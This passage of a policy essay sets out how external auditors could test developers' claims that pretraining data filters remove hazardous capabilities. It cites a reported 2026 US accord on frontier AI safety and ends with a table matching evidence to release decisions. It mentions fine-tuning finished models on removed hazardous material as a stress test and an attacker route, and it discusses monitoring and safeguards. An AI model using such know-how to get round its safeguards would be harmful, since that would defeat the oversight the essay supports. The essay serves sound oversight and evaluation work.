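The newest American commitments may provide such a person. In September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists its four layers as safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by company boards. Basu summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026).

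The companies have since agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. Stan (2026) adds in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards are due in January. The Chinese financial news site CFi.CN reports in *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (2026) that the companies will also publish a roadmap of technical controls by the end of the year, covering biosecurity among other subjects. A hazard filter could easily appear in such a roadmap. None of these published commitments specifies what evidence would show that a filter works.

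An auditor doesn't need a specific rule to ask good questions. If a developer cites small proxy runs, the auditor could ask for:

- the results of every paired run, including those that went badly, and the date on which the developer fixed its filter and training recipe
- the filtered models' own scores at each size, as well as the gap between them and the unfiltered models
- any forecast the developer recorded before the frontier run, and how it compared with the result
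- the leakage audit, including how many deliberately planted hazardous documents the reviewers caught
- the scores of a copy of the finished model fine-tuned on the removed material
- an explanation of how the training of the frontier model differed from that of the small ones.

The auditor could then remove all the small-model evidence from the safety case and check whether the rest still justifies release. If it does, the small runs are only supporting evidence and their weaknesses matter little. Otherwise, the release depends on extrapolating from small models, and the developer should say so openly.

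Auditors also need enough independence to report unwelcome findings. It would be sensible to borrow the EU Code's definition, which requires outside evaluators to have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and to reach their conclusions free from its control. That may be difficult when each company chooses its own auditor.

### Matching the evidence to the decision

The table sets out how much weight small-model evidence could reasonably carry in each decision. These weights are inferences from the evidence and rules discussed so far, and no law, code or company has adopted them. Relaxing another safeguard has its own row because it requires much stronger evidence than adding a filter does.

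| Decision | Acceptable weight for small-model evidence | Required confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a filter before training | High: it can be the main evidence | Paired runs at several sizes, with tests of leakage and of the harmless subjects the filter might damage |
| Starting a frontier run | Moderate: it can guide planning and spending | A forecast fixed in advance, a larger paired run if affordable, and other safeguards ready in case the filter fails |
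| Serving the model with classifiers and monitoring in place | Low to moderate: it can support a claim that the filter adds protection | Tests of the finished model with strong elicitation, a browser and documents |
| Relaxing a classifier or other safeguard because of the filter | Very low | The same tests, plus a leakage audit, a copy fine-tuned on the removed material and outside review |
| Publishing the parameters | Almost none: it can help explain a test result but can't replace one | A fine-tuned copy that stays below the threshold with tools, or strong evidence that attackers can't get the removed material; independent review and a staged release in either case |
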